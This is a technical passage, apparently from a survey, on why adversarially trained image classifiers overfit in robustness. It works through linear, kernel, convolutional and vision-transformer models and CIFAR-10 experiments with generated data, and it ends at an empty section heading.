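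In the same setting, with small gradient steps from zero, the clean test loss falls throughout training. At d/n = 4, the robust test loss starts at 1, dips below it, and then rises to 1.02. Deep networks on CIFAR-10 behave similarly, with steady clean error and rising robust error. But the linear model trains on clean inputs, and part of the benefit of stopping early comes from smaller predictions. At d/n = 8, the best penalty shrinks the weights almost to zero. In classification, the overall size of the weights doesn't affect the predicted label, so any benefit there would have to come from their direction.

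### Where adversarial training of a linear classifier ends

Under the per-pixel attack, the margin of a training example is m = y w·x − ε‖w‖₁. Both terms scale with w, so if some w makes every margin positive, doubling it doubles all the margins and lowers the loss. The weights therefore grow without bound, and only their direction converges. If w has length R and direction u, the exponential training loss is the sum of exp(−R·mᵢ(u)) over the examples. As R grows, the example with the smallest margin dominates this sum, and the loss falls fastest in directions that raise that margin.

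Li, Fang and colleagues (2019) prove in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* that the direction of the weights under gradient descent converges to the robust max-margin classifier, the unit-length classifier whose smallest margin after perturbation is largest. The result holds only when the perturbation radius is below the largest margin that any classifier achieves in the attack's norm. Above that radius, no classifier fits all the perturbed examples, and the loss has a finite minimizer. Adversarial training then equals ordinary training with an explicit penalty, which is on ‖w‖₁ for the per-pixel attack.

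Under an ℓ₂ attack, ordinary and adversarial training converge to the same direction, because the clean max-margin classifier is already the most robust one on the training points. After T steps, the remaining error in direction is of order 1/log T for ordinary training and about 1/√T for adversarial training, if the attack radius is chosen to suit T. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) similarly shows that gradient descent on clean data may need exponentially many steps to reach a large margin, whereas adversarial training needs only polynomially many. Adversarial training can therefore come close to its limit in a practical number of steps, while ordinary training stays far from it.

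### Stopping before the largest margin

For classification, Donhauser and colleagues label each example by the sign of its first input value, so w\* = (1, 0, …, 0). They train with the adversarial logistic loss under the per-pixel attack, plus a penalty λ‖w‖₂². As λ → 0, this gives the robust max-margin classifier.

In simulations with n = 1,000, d = 8,000 and ε = 0.1, lowering λ well past the point where the classifier fitted every perturbed training example substantially raised both the robust and the clean test error. Gradient descent with no penalty showed the same pattern over 500,000 steps, so early stopping helped too. Deep networks match this only in part, since their clean error usually holds steady or improves. The timing also differs, because robust error in deep networks usually rises after a cut in the learning rate, whereas the simulation started with a step size of 0.01 and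 doubled it every 30,000 steps up to step 300,000.

An unrestricted attacker can push an example across the true boundary, which acts like a wrong label. At ε = 0.1 this can happen to about 8% of the examples. To rule out this source of noise, Donhauser and colleagues repeated the training with consistent perturbations, which do not change the first input value. The robust error was similar, and a penalty still lowered it.

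The paper's second theorem gives the exact limits of both errors as d and n grow in proportion and the radius shrinks like 1/√d. The formulas depend on a small optimization problem that must be solved numerically, so the computed curves show the advantage of a penalty, but no closed-form inequality does. The theorem covers ridge penalties, and the only evidence for early stopping in classification is the simulation.

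### Why the largest margin can be fragile

Two quantities determine the robust error of a linear classifier on these data. One is c, the cosine of the angle between w and w\*. The other is the cost of the attack relative to the length of the weights, ν = ε‖w⊥‖₁/‖w‖₂. With φ and Φ for the standard normal density and distribution function,

$$\text{robust error}=\frac{\arccos c}{\pi}+2\int_0^{\nu}\varphi(x)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{cx}{\sqrt{1-c^2}}\right)dx .$$

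The first term is the clean error. Suppose c = 0.95, d = 8,000 and ε = 0.1, which gives a clean error of 10.1%. If w⊥ has normally distributed weights on all the inputs, the robust error is 97%. If w⊥ has weights of equal size on only ten inputs, the robust error is 14.5%. The sparsity of w⊥ therefore affects robust error far more than clean error.

Donhauser and colleagues conjecture that complete fitting destroys this sparsity. A strong penalty keeps the weights small enough that the logistic loss is nearly linear, so training maximizes the average margin. For consistent perturbations, the previous section's rule for the linear loss then applies, so an irrelevant input gets a nonzero weight only if the absolute value of its average exceeds ε. With n = 1,000, these averages have a standard deviation of 0.032, and about 13 of the 7,999 irrelevant inputs pass the threshold. The resulting classifier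 has a clean error of about 1.7% and a robust error of about 2.3%.

With a weak penalty, the smallest margin matters instead. The true classifier w\* has zero robust error here, but its smallest training margin is only about 0.001 because some of the 1,000 examples lie very close to the boundary. About 80 of them have a first coordinate below 0.1 in absolute value. Adding a small multiple of each of these examples to w\*, with the sign of its label, can raise their margins by 0.1 each. This also puts tiny weights on all the other coordinates, which lets the attack reduce every margin by about 0.07, but the smallest training margin still rises to more than 0.01. On new examples, the clean error is only about 0.3%, but the robust error rises from 0 to about 6%. This constructed classifier is not the max-margin solution, but it shows that a larger training margin can come with worse robustness.

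The simulations support the conjecture. As λ fell, the ratio of ‖w‖₁ to ‖w‖₂ rose, and the robust error closely followed it. Flipping some training labels even improved the unpenalized classifier, because with enough wrong labels it could no longer fit all the data and so avoided the max-margin solution. Using the best penalty still worked better than flipping labels. Under ℓ₂ attacks a penalty made almost no difference, as expected, since the attack then reduces the margin by ε‖w‖₂, which does not depend on how the weights are spread.

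The example also favours sparsity by design, since the true classifier uses a single input. Donhauser and colleagues chose this classifier to match the solutions that per-pixel adversarial training is biased towards. They checked for a similar effect in networks with one hidden layer, trained to distinguish handwritten 1s from 3s. To remove doubtful labels, they discarded every image that any of three networks needed more than 100 epochs to fit. The networks were still less robust at the end of training than at their best point during it.

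### Exact formulas and the number of parameters

Exact results like these rely on the convex Gaussian minimax theorem. The training problem contains a large random matrix, the n by d table of inputs. The theorem replaces this matrix with two random vectors while preserving the relevant limits, which reduces the problem to an optimization over a few numbers.

*Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) reduces adversarial regression under an ℓ₂ attack to five numbers. When the dimension d exceeds the number of examples n, a moderate training radius lowers the clean test loss, because the attack acts like a ridge penalty. With ten examples per dimension, adversarial training raises the clean loss once the radius passes a fairly small value.

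Their formulas also describe how the clean test loss changes as the number of parameters d grows at fixed n. In ordinary regression this loss peaks at d = n, where the model can first fit all its data, and then falls again. Adversarial training keeps this peak but moves it to larger d/n as ε grows. These curves show the clean loss, so they don't show whether extra parameters help or harm robustness.

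Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, answer that question for random-features regression, which trains only the N output weights of a two-layer network with a random first layer. The number of parameters, N, can therefore vary while d and n stay fixed. The true relationship between x and y is linear, with a weight vector of length 1.

Without an attack, the test loss is lowest with infinitely many features. With n/d = 3, no label noise and ε up to 0.5, the robust loss is lowest at a finite number of features above n, and adding more raises it. For ε of 1 or more, the robust loss peaks when the number of features exceeds n and then declines, but it never falls back to the loss of a model with no features. An attack with ε = 1 is very strong, since it can move the signal in x by a full standard deviation. Even at ε = 0.1, the robust loss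 can rise with every added feature when there are 100 or more examples per dimension. Simulations with d = 100 and n = 300 matched the formulas closely.

In the CIFAR-10 experiments in earlier sections, by contrast, wider networks had lower robust test error. A likely reason is that widening a real network improves the features it learns, whereas the features in this model are random. The linear-model result also compares models of different sizes, each at its own minimum of the training loss, so it does not describe test error rising during a single training run.

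In *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (2024), Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues derive exact limits for linear classifiers when some types of input feature are more robust than others. They find that defending all features uniformly works well. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (2024) extends this kind of analysis to the choice of penalty. *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) may be the most relevant of the three, because robust overfitting develops during training and this paper concerns the exact dynamics of stochastic gradient descent under ℓ₂ attacks.

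### When a complete fit is harmless

Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, reach the opposite conclusion. Their examples come from two clouds much like those of the previous section, with centres μ and −μ, but a small fraction η of the labels is wrong. They train a linear classifier on perturbed inputs, using gradient descent from zero on the exponential loss. The classifier eventually fits every training example, including the mislabelled ones. Its robust test error still approaches η, which is about the lowest possible value.

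The theorem assumes that d is at least of order n² log n and at least of order n‖μ‖², which makes the noise parts of any two training inputs nearly orthogonal. The proof shows that at every step the largest loss on a training example is at most a constant times the smallest. All the examples therefore influence the weights by comparable amounts, and the resulting classifier resembles the averaging classifier of the previous section.

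Suppose that averaging classifier has n = 50, d = 10,000, ‖μ‖ = 10, noise of variance 1 and five flipped labels. A mislabelled training example adds about 200 to its own score, because its squared length is about 10,000 and the average divides it by 50. The other examples lower the score by about 80, so the classifier fits the wrong label with a margin of about 120. On a new example, the average score is 80, about five standard deviations above zero, so the classifier makes almost no errors. An ℓ₂ attack with ε = 1 lowers the score by only about 16, or one standard deviation.

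The per-pixel attack is more damaging. At ε = 0.01 the same classifier is still almost never wrong on correctly labelled test examples, but at ε = 0.05 its error on them is about 18%, even though it still fits all its training examples under attack. That radius is only half the size of each entry of μ, which is 0.1 in this example. Chen, Cao and Gu's guarantee covers per-pixel radii of at most order ‖μ‖/d, which is 0.001 here if the constant is 1.

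Their bound on the robust error decreases very slowly with the number of steps t, through a term proportional to ‖μ‖ log n / log t. In this example, with all constants set to 1, that term falls below the signal only after about 10¹⁷ steps. In the experiments, 1,000 steps were enough to reach zero training error. As d grew, with n = 50 and 10% wrong labels, the robust error fell steadily to about 10% when ‖μ‖ was d^0.3 or d^0.4. When ‖μ‖ was d^0.2, too small for the theorem to apply, the error fell at first and then rose. They report similar trends for two-layer ReLU networks.

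### Which assumptions decide the outcome

The harm occurs with perfect labels and the harmless case has wrong ones, so label noise does not explain why the two results differ. The table lists the main differences for the per-pixel attack.

| | Donhauser and colleagues, classification | Chen, Cao and Gu |
|---|---|---|
| Data | One cloud, divided by a plane | Two clouds that move apart as d grows |
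| Wrong labels | None | A small fraction |
| Dimension | Proportional to n | At least of order n² log n |
| Correct examples near the boundary | A fixed share within any given distance | Almost none |
| Radius | Order 1/√d | At most order ‖μ‖/d |
| Complete fit | Worse than a penalized fit | Close to the best possible |

The examples near the boundary probably matter most. In a single cloud, some training points always lie almost on the boundary, and the max-margin classifier gives up sparsity to fit them. Two distant clouds have no such points except the mislabelled ones, and with d/n = 200 the classifier can memorize those with little harm. The attack norm also matters. Donhauser and colleagues found the harm in classification under per-pixel attacks and almost none under ℓ₂ attacks, and the guarantee of Chen, Cao and Gu tolerates a much larger ε under ℓ₂ attacks.

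Each result also depends on which complete fit the training algorithm selects. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, remove that dependence by studying the lowest robust loss achievable by any method that fits noisy labels closely. Requiring a close fit adds a term to this loss that, for a new input x, is the largest squared label noise among the training points within the attack radius. The attacker can move x onto one of these points, where the model reproduces that point's noise. More data makes this worse, since more training points fall within the radius. In a one-dimensional simulation with 80 examples, a method that fits the labels exactly had a loss of 0.09 without an attack and 0.83 at a radius of 0.05, while the loss of a smooth method that did not fit them exactly rose from 0.07 to 0.16.

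In high dimensions the extra error almost disappears. If 50,000 points were spread evenly over 3,072 dimensions, practically no new point would have a training point within 8/255 of it. The extra error is zero when the labels contain no noise, so it does not explain the harm that Donhauser and colleagues found. In their model the harm comes from the particular solution that training selects. Another complete fit could avoid it, because with noiseless labels w\* itself fits every training example, and a consistent attacker cannot make it misclassify a point.

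CIFAR-10 satisfies neither set of assumptions, because its d/n is only about 0.06. Replacing d with the number of weights in a PreActResNet-18 gives a ratio of about 220, well into the range where a complete fit is possible. But n² log n is about 27 billion, more than 500 times the number of weights in the largest network in the earlier experiments. These linear results don't settle whether a trained network behaves more like the harmful case or the harmless one, because that depends on the features it learns.

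## What small networks learn during adversarial training

The linear models of the previous section combine fixed features, whereas a network also changes its features as it trains. One line of theory avoids having to track these changes by studying networks so wide that their features barely move. Other proofs follow the features as they change, using small networks and inputs simple enough to make this possible.

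### Very wide networks

Near its starting weights θ₀, a network's output is approximately

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

In a wider network, each weight has to move less to fit the data. In the limit of infinite width, the linear approximation around θ₀ stays accurate throughout training, so the network behaves like a linear model whose features are the gradients at θ₀. The neural tangent kernel K(x, x′) is the dot product of these gradients at two inputs. It measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output at x.

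For squared loss and very small steps, ordinary training then has an exact solution. Let K be the n by n table of kernel values among the training inputs, k(x) the row of kernel values between x and those inputs, and r the initial errors on the training examples. After training time t, which is the number of steps times the step size,

$$f_t(x)=f_0(x)-k(x)K^{-1}\big(I-e^{-Kt}\big)\,r .$$

Fu and Wang (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, extend this theory to adversarial training. They prove that a linearized network closely approximates a wide, adversarially trained one, and they solve the linearized training for squared loss. In a simplified version, the attack enlarges the error on example i by a constant factor aᵢ ≥ 1. If A is the diagonal matrix of these factors, the exponential becomes $e^{-KAt}$. It still goes to zero as t grows, so the network ends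 up the same as if it had been trained without an attack. On this account, that is why long adversarial training of a wide network leads to robust overfitting.

Any robustness must then come from the middle of training, when the network has fitted only part of the labels. If ordinary kernel training stops at t = 10, it has fitted 99.995% of any part of the labels that lies along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue 1, but only 1% of a part with eigenvalue 0.001. Fitting all of the second part takes a weight change about 32 times as large as fitting a part of the same size with eigenvalue 1, and this larger change lets the output vary more sharply between inputs.

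Fu and Wang also turned their solution into Adv-NTK, a training algorithm for infinitely wide networks. On real image datasets, it made these networks about as robust as finite-width networks. This suggests that the linearized description can capture a robust network partway through training, but the experiments do not test whether real networks reach the predicted endpoint after long training.

Real networks stay far from that endpoint over usual training lengths. After 200 epochs of adversarial training, the Wide ResNet of Rice and colleagues still classified almost half of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly under attack, whereas ordinarily trained networks get almost none right. Not all linear models degenerate in this way either, since under the per-pixel attack adversarial training generally ends at a different linear classifier from ordinary training. The prediction therefore depends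 on the squared loss and on how the attack enters the equations.

### One signal patch among noise patches

Li and Li used a patch construction to show that a moderately sized network can memorize its training images robustly. They also ask whether training finds such a network. In their model, an input consists of several patches of d values each, like the squares of an image. One patch holds the signal yμw\*, where y is the label, μ is the signal strength and w\* is a fixed direction of length 1. The others hold Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, orthogonal to w\*. The noise carries no information about the label, but in high dimensions the noise of any two examples is nearly orthogonal, so a network can use it to recognize individual training examples.

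The network applies m weight vectors w₁, …, w_m, called filters, to every patch. It raises the responses to an odd power and adds them up. With the cube, which the proof uses, the output is, up to a constant factor,

$$f(X)=\sum_{r=1}^{m}\sum_{j}\,(w_r\cdot X_j)^3 .$$

During training, the attack may change only the signal patch, and only along w\*. Its best move shrinks the signal from μ to μ − ε. The margins are therefore

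$$\text{clean: }\;\mu^3U+V,\qquad \text{attacked: }\;(\mu-\varepsilon)^3U+V .$$

U = Σᵣ(wᵣ·w\*)³ measures how much of the signal the network has learned, and V is the contribution of the example's own noise. On a new example, V has a random sign because the network was not trained on that noise. The training loss is a weighted average of the clean and attacked logistic losses.

Let σ₀ be the standard deviation of the initial weights. The proof divides training into three phases.

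1. The network learns part of the signal. After about 1/(ασ₀μ³) steps, μ³U reaches a constant size, which is enough to classify clean inputs.
2. The growth of the signal stalls. The clean loss is now small and contributes little to the gradient. The attacked loss is still high, but its gradient along w\* is proportional to (μ − ε)³, which is tiny if ε is close to μ.
3. The network memorizes the noise. After about n/(ασ₀(σ√d)³) steps, V reaches a constant size for every training example, and the attacked training examples are now on the correct side of the boundary.

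At the end of training, clean test error and robust training error are close to zero, but robust test error is at least about one half. The network has learned enough signal to classify clean inputs, but for attacked inputs it relies on noise memorized from the training examples, which doesn't help on new ones.

The third phase takes longer than the first by a factor of about

$$n\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma\sqrt d}\right)^3 = n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^3,$$

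where the signal-to-noise ratio SNR compares the length of the signal with the typical length of a noise patch. More training data therefore delays memorization without delaying the learning of the signal, which fits the finding that extra data reduces robust overfitting.

The theorem explains a large robust gap alongside good clean accuracy, but it describes only the end of training, so it does not show that robust test error was lower earlier in training. When signal learning stalls, the signal already contributes so little to an attacked margin that the random response to a new example's noise may outweigh it.

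### An attack almost as strong as the signal

The theorem sets ε equal to μ(1 − 1/(√d·polylog d)). For d = 100, ignoring the logarithmic factor, ε is 0.9μ, so the attack leaves a tenth of the signal. Cubing then reduces the signal's contribution to a thousandth of what it would be without the attack.

Li and Li simulated a still stronger attack, with μ and ε both set to 10. Each input has two patches of 100 values with σ = 1, and the network has ten filters. They trained the network on 20 examples for 100 steps, with α = 0.1 and σ₀ = 0.01. By the formulas above, ignoring constants, the first phase should end at about step 1 and memorization should occur at about step 20. After training, robust accuracy was 100% on the training examples and 17.5% on test examples, while clean test accuracy was 98.5%.

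The low robust test accuracy is hard to interpret because an attack with ε = μ can erase the signal completely. Both classes then look the same, so no classifier can be more than 50% accurate under attack, and at least half of the test failures were unavoidable. Accuracy fell well below 50%, probably because the evaluation used a standard PGD attack, which can also change the noise patches.

A rough calculation shows that the result depends strongly on the radius ε. Learning the signal from attacked examples alone would take about 1/(ασ₀(μ − ε)³) steps. With the simulation's other values, that is 3 steps at ε = 0.3μ and 1,000 steps at ε = 0.9μ, while memorizing the noise takes 20 steps. The two times are equal at about ε = 0.63μ. Below that radius, the network should learn more of the signal before it has to memorize any noise.

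Real image data seem to lie on the safer side of this line, at least in pixel distance. On CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 is about 30% of half the smallest distance between training images of different classes, and on SVHN it is about 67%. But these distances include every difference between two images, and the features a network can use may be much weaker. Nobody has measured μ for the features of a trained network, so ε/μ for CIFAR-10 is unknown.

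Li and Li also tried to link memorization to the loss surface of real networks. They bound the robust generalization gap by a constant times

$$n^{-1/(d+2)}\;\mathbb E\Big[\max_{x'}\|\nabla_x \ell(f(x'),y)\|\Big],$$

where x′ ranges over the inputs within ε of a random new image x, and d is the full input dimension. For CIFAR-10 the first factor is 0.996, so the size of the dataset hardly matters in this bound. The second factor is the steepness of the loss around new images, which grew along with the gap in their CIFAR-10 run. But a network that loses robustness on test images will almost always have a steeper loss around them, whatever the cause.

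### Two-layer networks that overfit harmlessly

Wang, Zhang and Arora (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, prove that a network can fit its perturbed training data completely and still be close to the best possible on new data. Their inputs come from two clouds centred at the vectors μ and −μ, with noise of roughly unit size in every coordinate, and ‖μ‖ is the strength of the signal. A fraction β of the labels may be wrong. They train the first layer of a two-layer network by gradient descent against exact worst-case ℓ₂ perturbations. The result covers ReLU and smoothed versions of leaky ReLU.

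After enough steps, the robust training error is zero, including on the mislabelled examples. With high probability, the robust test error is at most

$$\beta+2\exp\!\left(-c\,\|\mu\|^2\Big(\frac{\|\mu\|}{C}\sqrt{\frac nd}-\frac{\varepsilon}{\|\mu\|}\Big)^2\right),$$

where c depends on the shape of the noise distribution and C is a constant. No classifier can do better than about β if the wrong labels are random, so a small second term means that the memorized labels did almost no damage.

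The proof relies on high dimension and a very small initialization. The first gradient step then dominates the initial weights, and after it the network already classifies every training example correctly. As in the linear result of Chen, Cao and Gu, all the examples keep a comparable influence on the weights from then on, so the network stays close to a classifier that averages the training inputs.

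Wang and colleagues question whether the linear result shows benign overfitting, because its proof does not establish that the robust training error becomes small. Their own proof does establish this and, unlike the kernel theory, allows the weights to move arbitrarily far from their starting point. They consider the second point important because earlier work had proved that keeping networks near their initialization conflicts with robustness.

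However, the guarantee covers only weak attacks. The bound requires ε/‖μ‖ to be at most √(n‖μ‖²/d)/C, and another assumption requires d to be at least C‖μ‖²n. Together they limit ε/‖μ‖ to C^(−3/2), which is about 3% for C = 10.

The experiments suggest that the effect extends beyond the theorem's conditions. They used a ReLU network of width 1,000 and 100 training examples, 10% of them mislabeled, with d = 1,000 and ε = 0.1‖μ‖. The robust training loss went to zero and the robust test error settled near 10%, even though d was far below the n² = 10,000 that the theorem requires. Larger d, weaker signals and stronger attacks all raised the robust error.

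For the averaging classifier, the harmless case ends as ε approaches ‖μ‖. With d = 1,000, n = 100, ‖μ‖ = 5 and 10% wrong labels, its robust error on correctly labelled new examples rises from about 0.03% at ε = 0.1‖μ‖ to about 72% at ε = 0.9‖μ‖. Even the best classifier, which uses the exact μ, has a robust error of 31% on these examples at the larger ε, because the inputs also have noise along the signal direction.

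Wang and colleagues argue that their theorem is consistent with robust overfitting in deep networks because it concerns particular data and limited attacks. They cite experiments in which a small radius prevented robust overfitting. These results agree with the slight decline in Wei and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs at 2/255, but they do not cover the usual radius of 8/255.

### A vision transformer at three radii

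A vision transformer splits an image into patches and combines them by attention, which computes a weight for each patch from the patches themselves. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studies a simplified version with one trained attention layer and a fixed output layer. As in Li and Li's model, one patch holds the signal and the others hold noise. The two classes have orthogonal signals of equal length μ. The attack may move every patch by up to ε in ℓ₂ distance.

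Their theorems distinguish three ranges of the radius.

- **Small:** When ε is at most of order μ/log d_h, where d_h is the size of the attention layer's hidden vectors, the attention learns to favour the signal patch, much as in ordinary training. Overfitting is harmless if n·SNR² is at least a constant.
- **Moderate:** When ε is larger but still at most of order μ, the perturbations prevent the attention weights from changing. Each of the M patches keeps a weight of about 1/M, so the network is in effect linear. Overfitting can still be harmless, but this needs a larger n·SNR² and about M times as many steps.
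- **Large:** When ε reaches μ, every classifier has a robust error of at least 25%.

In the first two ranges, the robust test error is at most $\exp(-C(\mu-\varepsilon)^2/\sigma^2)$. The exponent depends on $\mu-\varepsilon$, the signal that remains after the attack, as the argument about the convolutional network suggests.

The boundary of the third range is too high. Two orthogonal signals of length μ are √2·μ apart, so an attacker with ε = μ/√2 ≈ 0.71μ can move both to the point halfway between them. The two classes become indistinguishable, so every classifier has a robust error of at least 50%. The moderate range must therefore end below 0.71μ, which its unspecified constant allows.

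The data also contain no wrong labels, so the network can fit them without memorizing anything that contradicts the signal. This makes harmless fitting easier than in the model of Wang and colleagues.

In simulations with 2 to 22 training examples and ε = 0.05μ, well inside the small range, the line between high and low robust test accuracy followed n·SNR² = constant. At low SNR or small n, the training loss went to zero but robust accuracy did not steadily improve. Zhang and colleagues found the same n·SNR² pattern on MNIST, and report that it also held on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet and for a full-sized vision transformer. Because they rescaled these images and added Gaussian noise to set the signal-to-noise ratio, the experiments show that noisier images need more data, but not which side of the line ordinary images fall on.

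### A few examples that the network cannot learn

In Li and Li's model, the harm comes from an attack that nearly erases the signal. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* describes a second cause at a smaller attack radius. It uses almost the same model, with a cubic two-layer network and one signal patch per input, but some training examples have a different signal that the network cannot represent. The proof ensures this by keeping every filter orthogonal to that signal. The paper calls these examples unlearnable and the others learnable.

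If all the training examples are learnable, adversarial training learns the signal, the loss gradients shrink, and the response to noise stays near its initial size, so robust test error goes to zero. If a few examples are unlearnable, the network still learns the signal of the others, but its loss on the unlearnable ones stays high. Their gradients keep changing the weights until the network fits at least one of them by memorizing its noise. An attacker can then perturb new examples along the memorized noise direction, which raises robust test error on learnable examples to about one half. The theorem requires only a constant number of unlearnable examples, however large the training set is.

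The two times from the earlier three-phase analysis also appear in this model. Between them, the network has learned the signal but not yet the noise, so it should be robust by the same reasoning as in the learnable-only case. The model therefore predicts that robust test error is low and then rises, which is robust overfitting in the strict sense. The table compares the conditions in the four analyses of feature learning.

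| Model | Radius compared with the signal | Data | Robust test error after a complete fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | Almost equal | One signal, no wrong labels | About one half |
| Convolutional network with unlearnable examples | Larger than the noise per value, smaller than the signal | A few examples with an unusable signal | About one half (near zero without those examples) |
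| Two-layer network | A small share | Two clouds, some wrong labels | Near the share of wrong labels |
| Vision transformer | At most 0.71 of the signal | One signal per class, no wrong labels | Near zero if n·SNR² is large |

A few correctly labelled examples do great damage in the second row, while wrong labels are harmless in the third. Part of this difference comes from the attack. Wang and colleagues use the same attack in training and testing. In the unlearnable-example model, the training attack changes only the signal patch, but the test attack can change every value. In the paper's simulation, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.4 and ε is 0.5, so an unrestricted training attack could have set about 79% of the noise values to zero, making noise much harder to memorize.

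The paper argues that if training fails even against this limited attack, the examples themselves must be the cause. But the limited attack also leaves the noise intact for the network to memorize, so the restriction may partly cause the failure.

The convolutional models also don't match the timing of robust overfitting in deep networks. In both models, the time to memorize the noise is proportional to 1/α, so a lower learning rate delays it, whereas in deep networks a cut in the rate usually precedes the rise in robust test error. The proofs use gradient descent on the full training set with a constant step size, so they leave out the gradient noise of small batches, which may stop a real network from fitting its hardest images while the learning rate is high.

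### Shuffling the labels of unlearnable images

To find out whether real datasets contain unlearnable examples, the same study trained 60 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, using six training methods with ten random seeds each. It then attacked all 50,000 training images against each network, taken at its epoch of best robust test accuracy. All 60 networks misclassified the same 5,217 attacked images and correctly classified another 21,899. The remaining 22,884 had mixed results.

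The random-label experiment then shuffled the labels of the 5,217 unlearnable images and left all other labels correct. A ResNet-18 trained with PGD reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on these images, so it must have memorized them. Its robust test accuracy followed almost the same curve as with the correct labels, including the late decline. Shuffling the labels of an equal number of learnable images instead greatly reduced robust test accuracy.

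So the correct labels of the unlearnable images add almost nothing to robustness on new images. As in the model, the network memorizes those images as noise, whatever their labels. This is stronger evidence of memorization than a large robust gap, because it shows directly that the network learns almost nothing useful from about a tenth of its training data. The paper presents the result only as curves, so the size of any small difference is unclear.

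The experiment does not show that fitting these images causes the decline. Both runs fit them, so a decline in both is consistent with either these images or something else being the cause. Removing the images would be a better test. A second experiment comes close to this by building training sets from learnable images and replacing up to 20% of them with unlearnable ones. Robust test accuracy under PGD training declined more as the unlearnable share grew. But these sets exclude the 22,884 images with mixed results, so even the set with no unlearnable images is much easier than CIFAR-10, which may partly explain its milder overfitting.

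Distillation provides a further test because it changes the training targets but not the images. A small network learns to match the outputs of a larger, robust one (the teacher) instead of fitting the labels. If the teacher is uncertain about the unlearnable images, matching its outputs requires little memorization. The paper compared two teachers across five distillation methods. From its peak to the end of training, robust test accuracy fell by an average of 7.2 points with the teacher that was confident on these images and 0.5 points with the uncertain one. The uncertain teacher may also give softer targets for the other images, which could reduce overfitting on its own.

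Between the best and last checkpoints of PGD training, 10.2% of the test images went from correct to wrong under attack and 3.3% went the other way, a net loss of 6.9 points. The last checkpoint still classified more than 95% of the images that went from correct to wrong correctly when they were clean. These results also fit the signal-and-noise models, in which the learned signal is enough to classify a clean image but not an attacked one.

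## Tests with more data and larger networks

Several of the theories make predictions about data and network size that their papers did not test. The stability bound for approximately smooth losses contains a large term that does not shrink as the training set grows, so extra data should barely matter. The Gaussian and signal-and-noise models predict that it matters a lot. The exponential lower bound on network size, if it described natural images, would leave little to gain from adding weights at any practical size. These predictions can be compared with experiments on CIFAR-10 that used up to 300 million distinct training images and 366 million weights.

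### Generated images and the late decline

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, took extra images from a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into images step by step. The diffusion model was trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They trained Wide ResNet-28-10 networks with TRADES at ε = 8/255 for 400 epochs, on batches of 30% original and 70% generated images. An epoch is always 50,000 images, so every run takes the same number of steps.

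The table gives robust test accuracy in percent under 40-step PGD. The last column, calculated from the reported figures, is the average number of times the network had trained on each distinct image by its best epoch.

| Generated images | Best epoch | Best | Last | Drop (points) | Uses per image at best epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 55.66 | 46.47 | 9.19 | 91 |
| 50,000 | 171 | 56.96 | 50.02 | 6.94 | 86 |
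| 100,000 | 274 | 59.85 | 54.95 | 4.90 | 91 |
| 200,000 | 365 | 61.69 | 60.32 | 1.37 | 73 |
| 500,000 | 395 | 63.85 | 63.69 | 0.16 | 36 |
| 1 million | 394 | 64.67 | 64.50 | 0.17 | 19 |
| 50 million | 395 | 65.35 | 65.23 | 0.12 | about 1 |

With half a million generated images, the late decline almost disappears. The peak also rises by almost ten points across the table. The last checkpoint improves by 18.8 points in total, about half from the smaller decline and half from the higher peak. A theory that explains only the decline would therefore leave about half of the improvement from added data unexplained.

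The robust generalization gap shrinks too, though Wang and colleagues show it only as curves. Training accuracy falls and test accuracy rises as the number of images grows to about 500,000, after which the gap stops shrinking. Wang and colleagues report a gap of nearly 60 points without generated images, but a network with 46.5% robust test accuracy can have a gap of at most 53.5 points.

The timing of the best epoch is the clearest evidence against the stability bound. The bound puts the best stopping time at nearly the same step for any realistic dataset, but the best epoch moved from 91 to 274 when 100,000 generated images were added to the original 50,000, with the number of steps per epoch unchanged. Replacing the bound's worst-case constants with local ones that fall as the data grow could make it fit this result, but the explanation would then depend on how the data affect those constants.

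In the first four runs, robust accuracy peaked after the network had used each distinct image roughly 70 to 90 times. In the runs with larger sets, the network did not use each image that many times within 400 epochs. A peak after a fixed number of passes is consistent with both the αT/n term of the ordinary stability bound and the signal-and-noise models, in which the time to memorize the noise is proportional to n. The evidence is limited because there are only four such runs, and the learning rate changes during each run, which affects when the peak occurs.

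All of these networks used SiLU activations and a moving average of the weights. Smoother activations and weight averaging are two of the stability theory's remedies, but the network trained without generated images still lost nine points. The average covered only about the last 200 updates, so this does not rule out a benefit from averaging over the whole run.

### Training longer

Wang and colleagues also varied the length of training, using larger batches. Without generated images, training for 800 epochs instead of 400 lowered the best robust accuracy from 55.2% to 53.9%. With 20 million generated images, going from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised the final accuracy from 64.8% to 68.4%, and the last checkpoint was as good as the best one. With enough data, longer training is better, as is usual for neural networks.

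The longest of these runs is hard to reconcile with a simple account of memorization. One image in five was an original, so the network used each original image about 480 times. At the same batch size, the run without generated images peaked after 86 uses. If fitting a few hard images were enough to ruin the rule for new ones, as in the model with unlearnable examples, the damage should have appeared long before 480. Either the network never fitted those images, or fitting them does little harm when most of each batch is generated. Training accuracy on the original images alone would decide between these explanations, but Wang and colleagues do not report it.

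### Do generated images count as more data?

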